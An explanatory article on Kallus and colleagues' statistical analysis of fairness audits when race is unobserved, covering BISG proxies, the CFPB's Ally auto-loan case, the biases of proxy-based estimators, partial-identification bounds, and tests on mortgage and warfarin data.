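# Nathan Kallus on auditing algorithmic fairness when the protected class is unobserved

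## Race proxies in lending and health care, and the errors found in them, 2008 to 2019

A fairness audit checks whether the decisions of a lender, a health plan or an algorithm are less favorable to some groups than to others. The simplest audit requires data on the decision made about each person and the group that person belongs to. In most American consumer lending and much of American health care, data on group membership are missing, so analysts estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses, and compare the groups using those estimates.

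Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou, all then at Cornell University, analyzed this practice statistically in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). They proved that the size of a disparity generally cannot be determined from such data. Their result followed a decade of work with race estimates and several years of argument about the errors in those estimates.

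### Why the race column is empty

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Kallus and colleagues informally define disparate treatment as intentionally treating someone differently because of membership in a protected class, such as a race. Disparate impact means harming members of one protected class more than another, even through a policy that looks neutral. A credit-scoring program that never receives an applicant's race can avoid disparate treatment and still produce disparate impact, so checking it for discrimination requires comparing outcomes as well as reading its list of inputs.

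The simplest comparison is the demographic disparity. Write A for the protected class, with a for the advantaged group and b for the disadvantaged one, and Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable one such as loan approval. Then

δ = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

If a lender approves 60% of group a and 50% of group b, δ is 10 percentage points. That gap alone is not enough to decide any legal question. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, wrote in its *Supervisory Highlights* (2014) that a pricing disparity in car loans typically counted as discrimination unless the lender could show a legitimate business need that less disparate means would not serve as well. Critics doubted that credit law covered disparate impact at all. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) compared the wording of four anti-discrimination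 statutes side by side, writing "yes" under three and a question mark under the one on credit.

That statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is also the reason lenders hold no record of race. Its implementing regulation, Regulation B, generally forbids a creditor to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Home mortgages are the main exception, because a separate disclosure law covers them. For car loans, credit cards and student loans, a lender must not discriminate by race but generally must not ask about it, although it may invite applicants to volunteer the information for compliance checks. Health plans are also short of data on race, because collecting it is expensive and, as Kallus and colleagues note, many patients would rather not give their race for fear of how someone might use it.

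### Estimating race from a name and an address

Older methods used a surname or a neighbourhood alone. Marc Elliott and colleagues, health researchers at the RAND institute, combined the two in papers of 2008 and 2009, and called the result Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The CFPB later adopted it for loans other than mortgages and set out the recipe in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

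P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all six groups in the census classification. The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. The second is the share of the whole country's group r that lives in area g.

The agency's example is a person named Smith in California. Nationally, 22.22% of Smiths are Black, and 6.03% of Black American adults live in California. Multiplying these gives 0.0134. The same product for white Smiths is 0.7335 × 0.0791, or 0.0580, and the products for all six groups add up to about 0.0806. Dividing 0.0134 by 0.0806 gives a 16.6% probability that this Smith is Black. This is lower than the national 22.22% because a smaller share of Black Americans than of all Americans live in California. In practice, the area used is much smaller than a state, ideally a census block group.

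The multiplication is valid only if surname and location are independent given race. For example, Black Americans named Jones must be spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as other Black Americans. The CFPB acknowledged that the proxy would be less accurate if they favoured a particular neighbourhood. Greengard and Gelman have since analysed the bias this assumption causes and proposed using joint tables of surnames and places from state voter files, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

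A less obvious assumption caused larger errors in later tests. The formula treats borrowers as if they were representative of the general population, but in 2010, 12% of American adults were Black, compared with only 6% of mortgage applicants. When the CFPB ran BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with known race, the probabilities summed to 14,262 Black applicants, while the true number was 11,871.

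BISG still predicted race clearly better than surname or geography alone. For Black applicants, its correlation with reported race was 0.70, compared with 0.40 for surname and 0.58 for geography. Elliott and colleagues had found the same 0.70 correlation among health-plan members. But good predictions of race are not enough to measure a disparity, because the size of the estimate also depends on how the remaining errors are related to the decisions.

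### The Ally case

The best-known use of BISG came in December 2013. Ally, one of the largest indirect auto lenders in the United States, bought loan contracts from more than 12,000 car dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, let the dealer add a markup of up to 2 or 2.5 percentage points, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. The CFPB and the Department of Justice examined over 800,000 of these contracts, none of which recorded race. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), African-American borrowers paid about 29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in markup than similarly situated non-Hispanic whites. The gap was 20 basis points for Hispanic borrowers and 22 for Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers.

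Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, and the CFPB put the number of harmed borrowers at more than 235,000. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. Most of the money was compensation, though academic papers often combine the two sums and call them a $98 million fine or settlement. The CFPB's case page, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*, gives the same amounts, now below a notice that since April 2026 Regulation B has stated that the credit act does not authorize disparate-impact liability.

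According to its own documents, the CFPB got from race probabilities to basis points by running a regression on the probabilities themselves. In the order, it states that the probabilities were "used directly" in its statistical models, and its 2014 methodology paper rejects cut-offs. Baines and Courchane, two economists who attacked the agency's method, describe it the same way. These accounts contradict Kallus and colleagues, who describe BISG as a method that imputes race labels, and an earlier paper by Kallus and others, which lists the CFPB among those who give each person a single race once the probability passes a cut-off. However, the order's account of the method includes no equation, and alongside its published code the CFPB reserved the right to alter the procedure in particular analyses.

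The CFPB avoided cut-offs because they could undercount a group. With an 80% cut-off, its mortgage sample appeared to contain 8,314 Hispanic applicants instead of the actual 11,073. The agency also expected cut-offs to shrink estimated differences between groups, as random labelling errors usually do.

### Tests on mortgages, where race is known

Mortgage files contain self-reported race, so analysts can use them to test race proxies. An analyst estimates race with BISG, without looking at the self-reported data, and compares the resulting disparity with the one calculated from self-reported race. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, did this for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, using about 292,000 applications from a proprietary database.

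They first found that when BISG labelled applicants using an 80% cut-off, it identified only 24.2% of the African-American applicants. Lowering the cut-off to 50% raised this to 48.2%, but then 43.6% of the people labelled African-American were not. BISG missed more African-American and Hispanic applicants at higher incomes and credit scores. In census tracts less than 10% African-American, the 80% cut-off missed 98% of the African-American applicants. Those it did identify came disproportionately from segregated areas and had weaker credit.

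Baines and Courchane next dropped the cut-off and used the probabilities as the CFPB did. BISG now put the African-American share of applicants at 11.0%, when the true share was 7.8%, an overcount of 41%. For the loans that were made, they regressed the annual interest rate on race alone. The regression on true race showed that African-American borrowers paid 14.1 basis points more than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers 19.0 more. With BISG, the estimated gaps were 26.4 and 29.7 basis points. They pointed out that the two errors compound when an agency calculates damages, because it multiplies an inflated gap by an inflated number of victims.

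The study's sponsor had a stake in the result, and mortgages differ from car loans, so these percentages should not be used to scale down the Ally settlement. The result should not be dismissed either, because the CFPB's own sample contained an overcount in the same direction. The true gaps in the test were smaller than the estimated ones but still well above zero. A later study of car loans, published by the Chicago Fed (2023), used surname and location proxies with CFPB data and identified racial animus among dealers as the likely source of higher rates for Black borrowers.

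*Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) made a similar comparison using mortgage data. Kallus and colleagues cite both studies for the finding that imputed race tends to overstate the true disparity. By then this overstatement was fairly well documented, but no one had derived its cause or whether imputed race could also understate the disparity.

### Two estimators and their biases

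Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) gave the derivation in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. They set aside errors in the race model, such as the overcount above, and assumed that the auditor knows the exact probability P(A = u | Z) that a person with proxy Z (surname, address or both) belongs to group u. Even then, the estimated disparity can be badly wrong.

They studied two estimators. The thresholded estimator picks a cut-off q of at least one half, assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds q, discards anyone for whom neither does, and subtracts one group's average decision from the other's. The weighted estimator discards nobody. It counts each person in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities, so that the estimated approval rate of group u is

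Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ) · Ŷᵢ / Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ),

summed over all persons i.

Their second worked example makes the difference concrete. There are two neighbourhoods of 100 people each, and the only proxy is the neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Group a | Group b | Approval rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 people, 70% approved | 30 people, 80% approved | 73% |
| Low-income | 30 people, 20% approved | 70 people, 30% approved | 27% |

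Within each neighbourhood, the lender's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for group b than for group a. But most of group b lives where approvals are rare, so overall 55% of group a and 45% of group b get loans, a true disparity of 10 points in favour of a.

An auditor using a cut-off of one half labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as group a and everyone in the low-income one as group b, which gives an estimated disparity of 73 − 27 = 46 points. The weighted estimator puts the rate at 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% for group a and 40.8% for group b. The resulting disparity of 18.4 points is much closer to the true figure but still nearly double it.

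For the weighted estimator, Chen and colleagues showed that with unlimited data the error in group u's approval rate is

−E[Cov(1{A = u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u),

where 1{A = u} equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The reasoning is short. The true rate depends on the average of the product of membership and decision. The weighted estimator replaces membership by its average among people with the same proxy, and the average of a product differs from the product of averages by exactly the covariance. If membership and decision are unrelated among people who share a surname and address, the covariance is zero and the estimator is right. In the example, the covariance for group a is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.021 in each neighbourhood, and dividing by P(A = a) = 0.5 puts group a's rate 4.2 points too high. Group b's rate is 4.2 points too low, which accounts for the extra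 8.4.

The weighted estimator understates the disparity when the lender favours the advantaged group among neighbours, which is the case a regulator worries about most. It overstates the disparity if the lender favours the disadvantaged group instead.

Thresholding has two sources of error. Write Â for the assigned label. The three-term formula that Chen and colleagues give for the error in group u's rate simplifies to

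Δ₁ · P(A ≠ u | Â = u) − Δ₂ · P(Â ≠ u | A = u).

The first probability is the share of people labelled u who do not belong to u, and the second is the share of group u that the label misses. Δ₁ is the approval rate of people wrongly labelled u minus that of people rightly labelled u. Δ₂ is the approval rate of the members of u whom the label misses minus that of the members it catches. In the example, for group a, Δ₁ is 80 − 70 = 10 points, Δ₂ is 20 − 70 = −50 points, and both shares are 0.3. The error is therefore 3 + 15 = 18 points. Group b has an equal and opposite error, so the estimated gap between the groups is 46 points instead of 10. Most of the error for group a comes from Δ₂, because the members whom the auditor misses live where few people get loans.

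The two sources can also have opposite effects, so thresholding can overstate or understate a disparity. Suppose the lender approves 80% of group a and 40% of group b in both neighbourhoods. Location then has no effect of its own, and mislabelling only mixes the groups. Thresholding therefore gives a disparity of 16 points when the true one is 40, an underestimate of the kind the CFPB expected.

The CFPB described a different method, a regression on probabilities, which can be applied to the same neighbourhoods. It fits a straight line through the two approval rates and estimates the gap between a neighbourhood made up entirely of group a and one with no members of it. The neighbourhoods differ by 0.4 in their share of group a and by 46 percentage points in approval rate, so the estimated gap is 46 / 0.4 = 115 points. The table compares the methods, in percentage points, on this policy, on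 the one just described, and on the first example in the paper, where the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the other.

| Lending policy | True disparity | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second example | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
| 80% of a and 40% of b approved everywhere | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |

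The regression is exact when race matters and location has no separate effect, but very inaccurate when location has its own effect. This could explain the inflated gaps that Baines and Courchane found without a cut-off, since credit scores, and interest rates with them, vary by neighbourhood. The overcount of minority borrowers could also explain those gaps, and the study's test does not separate the two explanations.

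Chen and colleagues then analyzed about 17 million public mortgage records from 2011 and 2012. The records omit surnames, so the only proxy was census tract, which is weaker than BISG. Thresholding overstated the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly by understating the approval rates of the latter. Raising the cut-off q from 0.5 to 0.9 tended to increase the overestimate, and it increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. The overestimate was again due to location, because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. The weighted estimator understated the disparities.

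On mortgage data, an auditor could turn an overestimate of the racial disparity into an underestimate by changing the estimator, even with the same loans and the same proxy. Correcting either estimate requires knowing how approvals differ by race among people who share a proxy value. Chen and colleagues could calculate this because mortgage files record race. An auditor of a car lender or health plan without such records lacks the race data needed for the correction.

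## The 2019–2022 result: why the disparity cannot be pinned down, and its exact bounds

Kallus and colleagues worked out exactly how large or small the true disparity could be when an auditor has no race records. They submitted their paper to the journal *Management Science* in June 2019 and presented a version at the FAT* conference on algorithmic fairness in 2020. The journal published the final text online in April 2021 and in print in 2022, so citations of the result may give any of these four years.

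### Two datasets that nobody can join

The paper treats the audit as a problem of data combination. The primary dataset holds each person's decision Ŷ and proxies Z, and sometimes the true outcome Y, such as whether a borrower would repay. The auxiliary dataset, such as the census, holds race A and the same proxies but no decisions. Nobody can match the two datasets person by person, because they share no identifier such as a social security number. Political scientists face the same problem, which they call ecological inference, when they try to infer how each racial group voted from a precinct's vote totals and racial make-up.

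Kallus and colleagues first assume that the auditor has unlimited data and therefore knows the distribution of decisions, outcomes and proxies in the primary dataset, and of race and proxies in the auxiliary one. A disparity is identifiable if those two distributions allow only one value for it. If they allow several, collecting more of the same data cannot show which one is right.

The main text assumes that both datasets are random draws from one population. An endnote relaxes this assumption, since the bounds only require the probability of each race given the proxies, P(A | Z), to be the same in both datasets. For example, a lender may get more applicants from rich areas than from poor ones, but within each area its applicants must have the racial make-up that the census reports.

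### One free number in each neighbourhood

The high-income neighbourhood in Chen and colleagues' second example has 100 applicants, 70 of them in group a, and the lender approves 73 of the 100. The auditor knows these totals but not x, the number of approved applicants who belong to group a.

| | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Refused | 70 − x | x − 43 | 27 |
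| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The table has four unknown cells, but the totals give only three independent constraints, which leaves one number undetermined. Since no cell can be negative, x must lie between 43 and 70. Chen and colleagues built the example with x = 49, but an auditor who sees only the totals cannot tell whether x is 49, 44 or 69.

Proposition 2 of the paper generalizes this. The demographic disparity is unidentifiable for every pair of datasets in which the proxies leave both race and decision uncertain for some part of the population, meaning that P(A = a | Z) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) both lie strictly between 0 and 1 there.

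To prove it, Kallus and colleagues construct two populations that match both datasets but have different disparities. In the first, race and decision are independent among people who share a proxy value, which is always compatible with the totals. To create the second, they take people with the same proxy value and swap the decisions of some refused members of group a with those of equally many approved members of group b. This raises group a's approval rate and lowers group b's without changing the number of approvals or the size of either group. In the example, each swap moves the disparity by 2 percentage points.

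There are two ways to determine the disparity exactly. One is to use a proxy that predicts perfectly, meaning that at every proxy value, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. The totals then determine every entry in the table (Proposition 3). Surnames and addresses are far from perfect predictors of race.

The other is to assume that outcomes and race are independent given the proxies (Proposition 4). In the table, x would then be 70% of 73, or 51.1. Doing the same in the low-income neighbourhood reproduces the weighted estimate of 18.4 points. Kallus and colleagues showed that the other disparity measures also have a single value under this assumption.

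They consider the assumption unrealistic because the two datasets usually share only a few proxies. A surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that links race to loan approval. Credit histories, for instance, can differ by race within one street. The assumption also implies that a lender approves neighbours of different races at equal rates, which is something a fair-lending audit is supposed to check. The two datasets can never show that the assumption is false, because they are always consistent with some population in which it holds.

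### The bounds

At one proxy value, let p be the share of people approved and q the share who belong to group a. The share who are both cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. If p and q add up to more than 1, the two sets of people must overlap by at least the excess. So

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share approved and in group a ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, a classical result that analysts of financial risk also use. To turn them into bounds on group a's approval rate, average each side over all proxy values and divide by the group's share of the population:

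E[max(0, p(Z) + q(Z) − 1)] / P(A = a) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ E[min(p(Z), q(Z))] / P(A = a).

Group b's bounds come from the same formula with its own shares. The lowest possible disparity is group a's lower bound minus group b's upper bound, and the highest is group a's upper bound minus group b's lower bound (Proposition 7).

In the high-income neighbourhood, between 43 and 70 members of group a get loans. In the low-income one, 30 of the 100 applicants belong to group a and the lender approves 27 applicants, so between 0 and 27 members of group a get loans. Group a has 100 members in all, so its approval rate lies between 43% and 97%. By the same steps, group b's rate lies between 3% and 57%. The disparity can therefore be anything from −14 to +94 points.

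The next table shows four populations that would look identical to the auditor. Each entry is a number of approved applicants.

| Population | High-income, a (of 70) | High-income, b (of 30) | Low-income, a (of 30) | Low-income, b (of 70) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest disparity | 43 | 30 | 0 | 27 | −14 |
| The example itself | 49 | 24 | 6 | 21 | 10 |
| Independence given neighbourhood | 51.1 | 21.9 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
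| Highest disparity | 70 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 94 |

The table also helps explain why the bounds are sharp. Group a's lowest approval rate and group b's highest can occur in the same population, because the number of approvals in each neighbourhood is known, so giving group a as few as possible gives group b as many as possible. Gradually swapping approvals between the groups moves the disparity from one end of the interval to the other, so every disparity in between is also possible. No analysis of the same two datasets can therefore narrow the interval without a further assumption.

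This is why Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate from such data "spurious". The thresholded estimate of 46 points and the weighted estimate of 18.4 both fall inside the interval, and the data give no reason to prefer either to the true 10, or to −5. The bounds can still rule out some bad estimates, such as the 115 points that the regression on probabilities gave for this lender, which no population could produce.

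The lender that decides by neighbourhood alone approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the other. The auditor then knows that 70 members of group a and 30 of group b get loans, so both bounds equal the true disparity of 40 points. The bounds coincide because neighbourhood predicts the decision perfectly, even though it is as weak a proxy for race as before. The thresholded estimate of 100 points for this lender contradicts the auditor's own data.

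Nearly perfect prediction also narrows the interval. If the lender approves 95% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 5% in the other, the interval runs from 30 to 50 points. An auditor could not say exactly how large the disparity is, but could be confident that it favours group a.

At each proxy value, the distance between the two Fréchet–Hoeffding limits equals the share of people who are approved, refused, in group a or in group b, whichever is smallest. Averaging this distance over proxy values and multiplying by 1/P(A = a) + 1/P(A = b) gives the width of the disparity's range. In the original example, the smallest share is 27% in both neighbourhoods, so the width is 0.27 × 4 = 1.08, or the 108 points between −14 and +94. If a lender approves 90% of all applicants and half of the applicants come from each group, the disparity must be within 20 points of zero, even if the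 auditor has no proxy.

All of these figures depend on correct race probabilities. Suppose the applicants to the lender that decides by neighbourhood alone are more segregated than the residents, with group a making up 80% of applicants in the high-income area and 20% in the other. The true disparity is then 60 points, but an auditor who uses the census shares of 70% and 30% would still calculate exactly 40, with no range to suggest a problem. Bounds built on the wrong probabilities can exclude the true disparity, and neither dataset would reveal the error, because the primary one doesn't record race. This is a practical concern, given that the CFPB's race probabilities overcounted Black mortgage applicants by about a fifth.

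### Disparities among people who deserved approval

A gap in approval rates may partly reflect a gap in how many applicants would repay. The true positive rate disparity removes that part by comparing only people whose true outcome is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).

For loans, this is the difference in approval rates among applicants who would repay. Calculating it requires the true outcome Y for everyone in the primary dataset. That is a serious obstacle in lending, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. In medicine, the true outcome is sometimes available for all patients.

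Bounding this measure is harder because of the denominator. For the demographic disparity, the auditor divides by the size of each group, which the auxiliary dataset supplies. Here the divisor is the number of group members with a positive true outcome, and no dataset records that. Write N for the share of the population that is in group a, deserving and approved, and M for the share that is in group a, deserving and refused. Group a's true positive rate is N / (N + M), which rises with N and falls with M. Its upper bound therefore combines the largest possible N with the smallest possible M:

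E[min(p₁₁, q)] / (E[min(p₁₁, q)] + E[max(0, p₀₁ + q − 1)]),

where p₁₁ is the share of people at a given proxy value who are deserving and approved, and p₀₁ the share who are deserving and refused. The lower bound combines the smallest N with the largest M. As before, the extremes for group a coincide with the opposite extremes for group b, and subtracting gives the interval for the disparity (Proposition 8).

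Sharpness takes more work here. The largest N and the smallest M must be possible in the same population, and group a must still have the right total size. Kallus and colleagues checked the possible cases one by one and found that undeserving applicants can always make up the difference. (The journal version prints "max" in one of the weights where the derivation needs "min".)

An unknown denominator can make the range much wider. Suppose there is no useful proxy and 100 applicants are split evenly between groups a and b. The lender approves 60, of whom 40 would repay, and refuses 40, of whom 20 would repay. The demographic disparity lies between −80 and +80 points. The true positive rate disparity can be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, which is the full possible range.

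Proposition 2 also covers this measure, provided that all four combinations of decision and true outcome remain possible at some proxy values where race is uncertain. Kallus and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient for a single answer. This is true for the demographic disparity, but here the conditions are not strictly necessary. If a lender approves every applicant who would repay, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and the disparity is zero, however poor the proxies are.

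The same method bounds disparities in the true negative rate. Exchanging Y and Ŷ also gives bounds on differences in the share of approved borrowers who repay.

### Smoothness assumptions

Some of the populations that produce these intervals look far-fetched. In the original example, the disparity reaches +94 points only if the lender approves all 70 members of group a in the high-income neighbourhood and just 3 of the 30 members of group b there. To exclude that case, an auditor needs an assumption from outside the data.

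Kallus and colleagues propose one about similar proxy values. If two applicants have nearly the same income, for example, the racial make-up of approved applicants should be nearly the same at both incomes, and likewise for refused applicants. Formally, for any two proxy values z and z′,

|P(A = u | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z) − P(A = u | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

for each group u and each decision ŷ, where the auditor chooses the distance d. For the true positive rate, the condition applies within each combination of decision and true outcome. The auditor can no longer bound each proxy value separately, because the choice at one restricts the choice at others. Finding the extremes now takes a linear program, a standard kind of optimization in which the target and all the constraints are linear.

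In the two-neighbourhood example, the choice of d can settle the sign of the disparity. In the population with the lowest disparity, group a makes up 59% of approved applicants in the high-income area and none in the low-income one. If the auditor allows a difference of at most 50 points, that population is ruled out, and the interval shrinks from [−14, +94] to about [+1, +94]. The population with the highest disparity seemed hard to believe, but it meets the condition because group a makes up 96% of approved applicants in one area and 100% in the other. The upper end therefore does not move.

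A stricter limit of 30 points gives roughly [+36, +94], which excludes the true value of 10. The auditor would get no warning, because some populations fit both the limit and the data. In other datasets, no population fits both the data and a very strict limit, so the auditor knows that the limit is wrong. But the data cannot confirm that a limit is right, and Kallus and colleagues say that it must be justified by knowledge of the subject.

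### Three or more groups

With White, Black and Asian applicants, there are two disparities to bound, White–Black and White–Asian, and computing a separate interval for each loses information. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants, the applicants are 50 White, 25 Black and 25 Asian, and there is no useful proxy for race. Each disparity, taken alone, can be anything from −100 to +100 points. But if the White–Black disparity is −100, the lender approves every Black applicant and no White ones. The remaining 25 approvals must then go to the Asian applicants, so the White–Asian disparity is also −100.

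The partial identification set is therefore a region in the plane, and each point in it is a pair of disparities that could occur together. To trace the region's outline, Kallus and colleagues pick a direction, such as "raise the White–Black disparity and lower the White–Asian one equally", and solve a linear program to find the region's farthest point in that direction. The whole region lies on one side of the line through this point at right angles to the direction. Repeating this for many directions produces lines that enclose the region from outside, and joining the farthest points gives a shape that fits inside it. The two outlines converge as the number of directions grows. Kallus and colleagues recommend the outer one because it is certain to contain the true set, apart from errors in estimating the probabilities. The smoothness condition can be added to the same linear programs as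 extra constraints.

For the true positive rate, the unknown denominators make the problem nonlinear. Kallus and colleagues fix trial values for each group's deserving members as a share of the whole population, which makes the problem a linear program again. They solve it for each point on a grid of trial values and keep the largest result. The region can have dents, which this method fills in, so with three or more groups the plotted set may include some combinations of true positive rate disparities that no population could produce.

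## How wide the bounds were for mortgages and warfarin doses

The intervals so far assume that the auditor has unlimited data. A real auditor has a limited number of loan files, so the endpoints also contain sampling error. More files would reduce this error but not the ambiguity caused by missing race data. Suppose the auditor of the two-neighbourhood lender saw a random sample of 100 applicants from the high-income neighbourhood. The estimated approval rate there would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 would cut this to about 0.4 points, but the range of possible disparities would still be about 108 points wide.

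Kallus and colleagues set sampling error aside in the first version of their paper, because it vanishes as the sample grows, and later added a method for measuring it. They tested the bounds on mortgage applications and on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Both datasets record race, so the researchers could hide it, calculate the bounds and check them against the true disparity.

### Estimating the endpoints

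An auditor can estimate the approval and race probabilities in the bounds with any standard prediction method, such as logistic regression or a random forest. But if the auditor plugs these estimates directly into the formulas for the bounds, errors in the two models carry over into the endpoints in a way that generally rules out a standard confidence interval.

To avoid this, Kallus and colleagues split each dataset into several parts, or folds. They predict each fold with models fitted only on the other folds, so that a model can't overfit the data it is applied to. They then add correction terms that cancel most of the remaining error.

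In the two-neighbourhood example, suppose the fitted model puts the approval rate in the high-income neighbourhood at 76%, when the true rate is 73%. Group a makes up 70% of applicants there, so the smallest possible share who are both approved and in group a is estimated as 0.76 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.46, when it should be 0.43. The correction is the average difference between the actual decisions and the model's predictions in the held-out fold. If 73% of the applicants in that fold got loans, the correction is 0.73 − 0.76 = −0.03, which brings the estimate to 0.43. A similar term, computed from the auxiliary dataset, corrects the race model. The two models can therefore be fairly rough, as long as they approach the truth at some modest rate as the data grow.

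The correction can fail at the kinks, where the max or min in the formula switches from one quantity to another. In the low-income neighbourhood, the lender approves 27% of applicants and 30% belong to group a, so the largest possible overlap is the smaller number, 27%. If the model wrongly estimates the approval rate at 31%, 30% appears to be the smaller number, so the method corrects group a's share instead of the approval rate. The resulting estimate of the overlap is 30%.

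This error cannot exceed the true gap between the two quantities, so it is small where a mix-up is likely. Kallus and colleagues still have to assume that not too many people have proxy values very close to a tie, an assumption statisticians call a margin condition.

Under these conditions, the estimated endpoints are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower endpoint to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper one. In large samples, it covers the whole partial identification set at least 95% of the time. This interval is somewhat conservative, and Kallus and colleagues give a more complicated version with exactly 95% coverage in an online appendix. If the confidence interval excludes zero, the auditor can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the data are compatible with zero disparity.

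This applies to comparisons between two groups. For three or more groups, or with a smoothness assumption, Kallus and colleagues used plain plug-in estimates. They proved that these converge to the right answer when the proxies take finitely many values, but left confidence regions to later research.

### Mortgages

The mortgage data came from the public files that lenders submit under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Kallus and colleagues selected White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants from 2011 and 2012 with incomes of up to $100,000. They used a random 0.1% of these records, 14,903 applications, as the primary dataset and the full set, which must have held about 15 million, as the auxiliary one.

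The public files contain no surnames, so this was not a test of BISG. They also do not record defaults, so only the demographic disparity could be studied. The proxies were county, annual income, or both.

Kallus and colleagues first compared each racial group with the other two combined. Every interval contained the true disparity, but all were fairly wide and included zero. Sampling error added little to their width.

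The paper plots these intervals without giving their endpoints in the text, but some arithmetic suggests why they were wide. None of the proxies helped much in predicting approval. Without any proxy, the entropy of the approval decision (a measure of its unpredictability) was about 0.5, which in natural logarithms corresponds to an approval rate of roughly 80%. Suppose a county had 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 got loans and 60 were Black, close to the national share of mortgage applicants in 2010. The 200 applicants refused could include all 60 Black applicants or none of them. The approval rate for Black applicants could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, while the rate for everyone else must be between 79% and 85%. The disparity could range from 21 points in favour of Black applicants to 85 points against them.

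Data from more counties may not narrow the range. If Black applicants are 6% of the total but fewer than the refusals in every county, the overall range is still 106 points, however unevenly those applicants are spread. The range starts to narrow only when some places have more Black applicants than refusals. Census tracts and surnames separate racial groups more sharply than counties do, so an auditor who had both would get intervals no wider than the county ones, and possibly much narrower. The mortgage records include tracts, but the study used counties, so we can't tell from it how wide the CFPB's interval would have been with BISG.

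Every interval contained the truth, but this is limited evidence that the method would work in a real audit. The 14,903 applications were a random sample of the auxiliary records, so the racial make-up at each proxy value was the same in both datasets, apart from chance. In that case, the theory guarantees that the intervals contain the truth if the probabilities are well estimated. A real audit has no such guarantee, as the CFPB's overcount of Black mortgage applicants showed.

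The small sampling error may not carry over to real audits either. Kallus and colleagues estimated both approval rates and racial make-up from the full auxiliary dataset, but a real auxiliary dataset contains no decisions. With only the 14,903 applications, an auditor would have about five for each of the roughly 3,000 US counties, too few to estimate most counties' approval rates well.

Kallus and colleagues also considered the White–Black and White–Asian disparities together. Income alone gave the largest set of possible pairs of disparities. County gave a smaller set, and adding income to county barely shrank it. When they imposed the smoothness assumption on the income-only analysis, the set shrank enough to show that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. That conclusion was correct, but the size of the gap and the direction of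 the White–Asian disparity remained very uncertain.

Even this modest conclusion depended on the strictest smoothness limit that the data allowed, and a looser limit would have fitted the data just as well. Kallus and colleagues judged it nearly impossible to draw reliable conclusions about the disparity from these proxies.

### Warfarin doses

Patients vary greatly in how much warfarin they need, and a wrong dose can cause serious harm. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose physicians had found the right dose by adjusting it over a few weeks. They set the true outcome Y = 1 for patients who needed more than 35 mg a week. They fitted a linear regression to predict each patient's dose and set Ŷ = 1 if the prediction was above 35 mg.

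The true positive rate here is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the regression recommends one. A low rate for a group means more of its high-need members would get too little of the drug. The study did not report the opposite error, recommending a high dose to someone who needs a low one. A rule that leans towards low doses for one group could have a low true positive rate for that group but rarely make the opposite error.

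Kallus and colleagues randomly split the patients into primary and auxiliary halves. One proxy was the patient's variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, which strongly predict the right dose and are highly correlated with race. The other was the patient's current medications.

The warfarin results were much clearer than the mortgage results. With genotype alone, every value in the interval implied a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for the others. Neither genotype nor medication alone was enough to tell whether Black patients had a higher or lower rate than the rest. With both proxies, the rate for Black patients was higher, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

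In the three-group analysis, using genotype as the proxy was enough to show that White patients had a higher rate than Asian patients, and adding medication showed that the gap was large. It stayed unclear with every proxy whether White or Black patients had the higher rate. Black patients did have a higher rate than all other patients combined, but that group includes Asian patients, whose low rate pulls down its average, so Black patients' rate may not be higher than White patients'.

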